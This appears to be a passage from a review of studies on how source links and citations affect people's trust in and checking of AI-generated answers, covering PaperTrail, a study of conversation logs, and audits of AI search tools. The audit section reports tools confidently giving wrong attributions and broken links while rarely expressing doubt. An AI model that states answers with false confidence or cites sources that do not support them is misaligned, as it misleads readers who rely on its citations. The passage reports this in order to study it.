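*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for researchers who write about scientific papers. It splits both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. The interface shows which claims in the answer have support and, in red, which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out. A bar shows what share of the relevant claims the answer covers.

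Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and, for another, an ordinary interface that showed the source passage when they clicked on a sentence. In one task they edited a 300-word AI draft comparing four papers about Mars missions. In the other they edited a draft defending one of those papers against critical reviewers. The comparison is useful because both interfaces linked to sources, so they differed only in the finer detail that PaperTrail added.

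| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Ease of use and related ratings | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by a moderate amount (a standardised difference, d, of 0.44), but people left just as much of the draft unchanged. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by counting the word changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, ignoring common words such as "the":

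reliance = 1 − (number of word changes) / (number of words in the longer version)

The researchers offer several explanations for the gap. Learning a complicated interface may have taken effort away from editing. People may have become more sceptical of the AI while trusting PaperTrail to warn them about problems. The interface may also have raised trust for some people and lowered it for others, so that the effects on editing cancelled out. The researchers also suggest that people fall back on quick judgements when checking is hard work, and that participants never found out whether their edits had made the text more accurate.

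Participants' comments support the first explanation. Over half mentioned the lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and one person called the system "excruciatingly slow". Another said they relied on the AI more because time was short. A third participant had read none of the papers and thought the AI was "close enough to complete the task at hand".

The measure of reliance may also have missed useful edits. If a draft has 200 counted words and the reader corrects one false figure, reliance falls only from 1 to 0.995, even though that could be the most important edit. Rewriting half of the draft for style would lower it to about 0.5. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail may have led people to make better edits without making more of them. With only 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest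 change in behaviour.

The sample may make both interfaces look better than they are. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, including some who had finished quickly without using the systems' features and some who had been discouraged by the slow responses. In ordinary work, such people would probably have accepted the draft as it was.

### Why the results differ

Links seem to help most when they lead to evidence that can contradict the answer. In Traceable Text, the links lead to the patient's own note, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, they lead to independent web pages. In highlighted chain of thought, they lead back to the question, which contains nothing that would expose a mistake in the arithmetic.

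The effort of checking also matters. In Traceable Text, moving the pointer over a claim showed the source passage in a note of about 300 words. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question as those who didn't. PaperTrail's users worked with four technical papers of 11 to 16 pages, and after finding a problem they still had to rewrite the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' participants disliked the clutter, and one complained that they could read only a line or two at a time on a laptop.

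Time pressure probably made this worse. The students with highlights may have been faster because they stopped checking sooner, so their speed may not be a benefit, though Nguyen and colleagues count faster checking as one. In the Traceable Text experiment, by contrast, people were both faster and more accurate.

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant sources and warn that broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) gives some support to this worry. In about 3,000 ratings, people trusted answers with citations more than those without, by 0.39 points on the study's scale. Random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points, so by these estimates people would still trust an answer with random citations slightly more than one with none. People trusted answers with five citations no more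 than answers with one, so they seem to respond more to the presence of a citation than to the amount of evidence.

That study measured only self-reported trust, which is a poor guide to behaviour. People using PaperTrail reported less trust but did not edit more, while Traceable Text helped people give far more correct answers without raising their reported confidence. Anyone relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that PaperTrail made people more careful, and would have missed most of the benefit of Traceable Text. A company choosing between interfaces would do better to measure separately how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because an average can hide a large loss like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

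### No equivalent test of causal heat maps

These experiments all concern support, and none showed readers a map of what caused the output. No published experiment seems to have given readers causal heat maps whose accuracy the researchers knew. The closest are Eidt and Feldhus's study, which tested whether students could understand ELIA's displays, and MExGen's human evaluation, in which practitioners said which maps they preferred. Neither can show whether an accurate map helps people or how much harm an inaccurate one does.

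Researchers could use the hidden-password tests to run the missing experiment, because they know which sentence the model needed. They could show one group a map that highlights that sentence, a second group a map with just as much colour on other sentences, and a third group no map. Each person would predict how the answer would change if a particular sentence were deleted or edited. The second group is essential because, without it, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from highlighting the right sentence or from the colours making people read more carefully.

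A misleading map might also harm readers more than developers, because developers can rerun the prompt. The results on highlighted chain of thought suggest that readers with little time could accept a convincing map without checking further, though a heat map over a long document is a very different display.

### Checking in recorded conversations

Participants in an experiment know they are supposed to judge an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what people do unprompted, using 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message. The conversations are all in English and come from two collections. One contains conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity shared publicly up to October 2025, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations donated by users, up to July 2025.

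A language model sorted the users' replies into checking, challenging and accepting. Checking meant asking for a source, an explanation or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" Challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. Accepting meant carrying on without doing either. About a quarter of the pairs fit none of these categories, often because the answer contained nothing to check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 pairs.

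That doesn't mean people check more than a quarter of what AI systems tell them. The study leaves out every answer that received no reply, including those that people read, believed and acted on. It also doesn't record whether anyone clicked on a link or looked the matter up elsewhere, so a person who did so and then carried on counts as accepting the answer. But asking the AI whether it is sure counts as checking, even though the person is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. The records also don't show whether a challenge was justified.

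The model's labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed 200 examples of each kind and agreed with the model on 89% of the replies it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging. Nobody has measured how many such replies the model missed.

Wording that refers to research, experts or another outside authority appeared in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, while only 1.33% included a web address. In a small check, the software that detected such wording was right about two thirds of the time, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. Even then, answers referred to an authority far more often than they included a web address, and a phrase such as "according to the official notice" doesn't give readers a source they can open.

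It is less clear how far the gap reflects what people saw on their screens. Perplexity is built around showing sources, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address. Of its answers with citation-like wording, 40% have no source in the released records. Some of the missing sources may have been visible to users but lost when the conversations were saved.

When an answer contained a web address, users were 1.7 times as likely to check it and 1.9 times as likely to challenge it, rather than accept it, after Biswas and Lin adjusted for factors such as topic and answer length. Links may prompt users to scrutinize answers, or they may just as plausibly appear in conversations where the user is already asking for evidence. The records don't show which explanation is right.

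Users also varied widely in how often they questioned answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, they questioned over 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help and information seeking than in writing. Kim and colleagues found a similar divide: most people never opened a source, while a minority opened one every time. An interface that helps habitual checkers may therefore do little for everyone else.

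### Audits of citations in AI search

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools gave links that worked: ChatGPT Search, two versions of Perplexity, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool a passage from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

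The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, answering 37% incorrectly, while Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, sometimes even when it had named the right article.

The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the cheaper ones, but also more wrong answers, because they less often declined to answer. A reader who sees a definite answer with a link can't easily tell whether the answer is correct or wrong until the link fails.

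Identifying the origin of a quotation is an unusual request, and Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that the test may not reflect how people normally use these tools. Some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, in which case the right response was to report the block. Each query was run only once, and another run might have given different answers. The figures therefore don't measure the share of bad citations in everyday answers.

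The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a later audit with the BBC and others, using ordinary questions about the news, and published the results in October 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*, the 22 organisations examined 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one major problem in 45% of them and serious sourcing problems in 31%. EBU (2025) adds that 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

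Products again differed widely. ASIS International reports that Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the others stayed below 25%. For questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37%. Both audits describe products from 2025, and because results changed that fast within one year, their percentages are a poor guide to the same products in late 2026.
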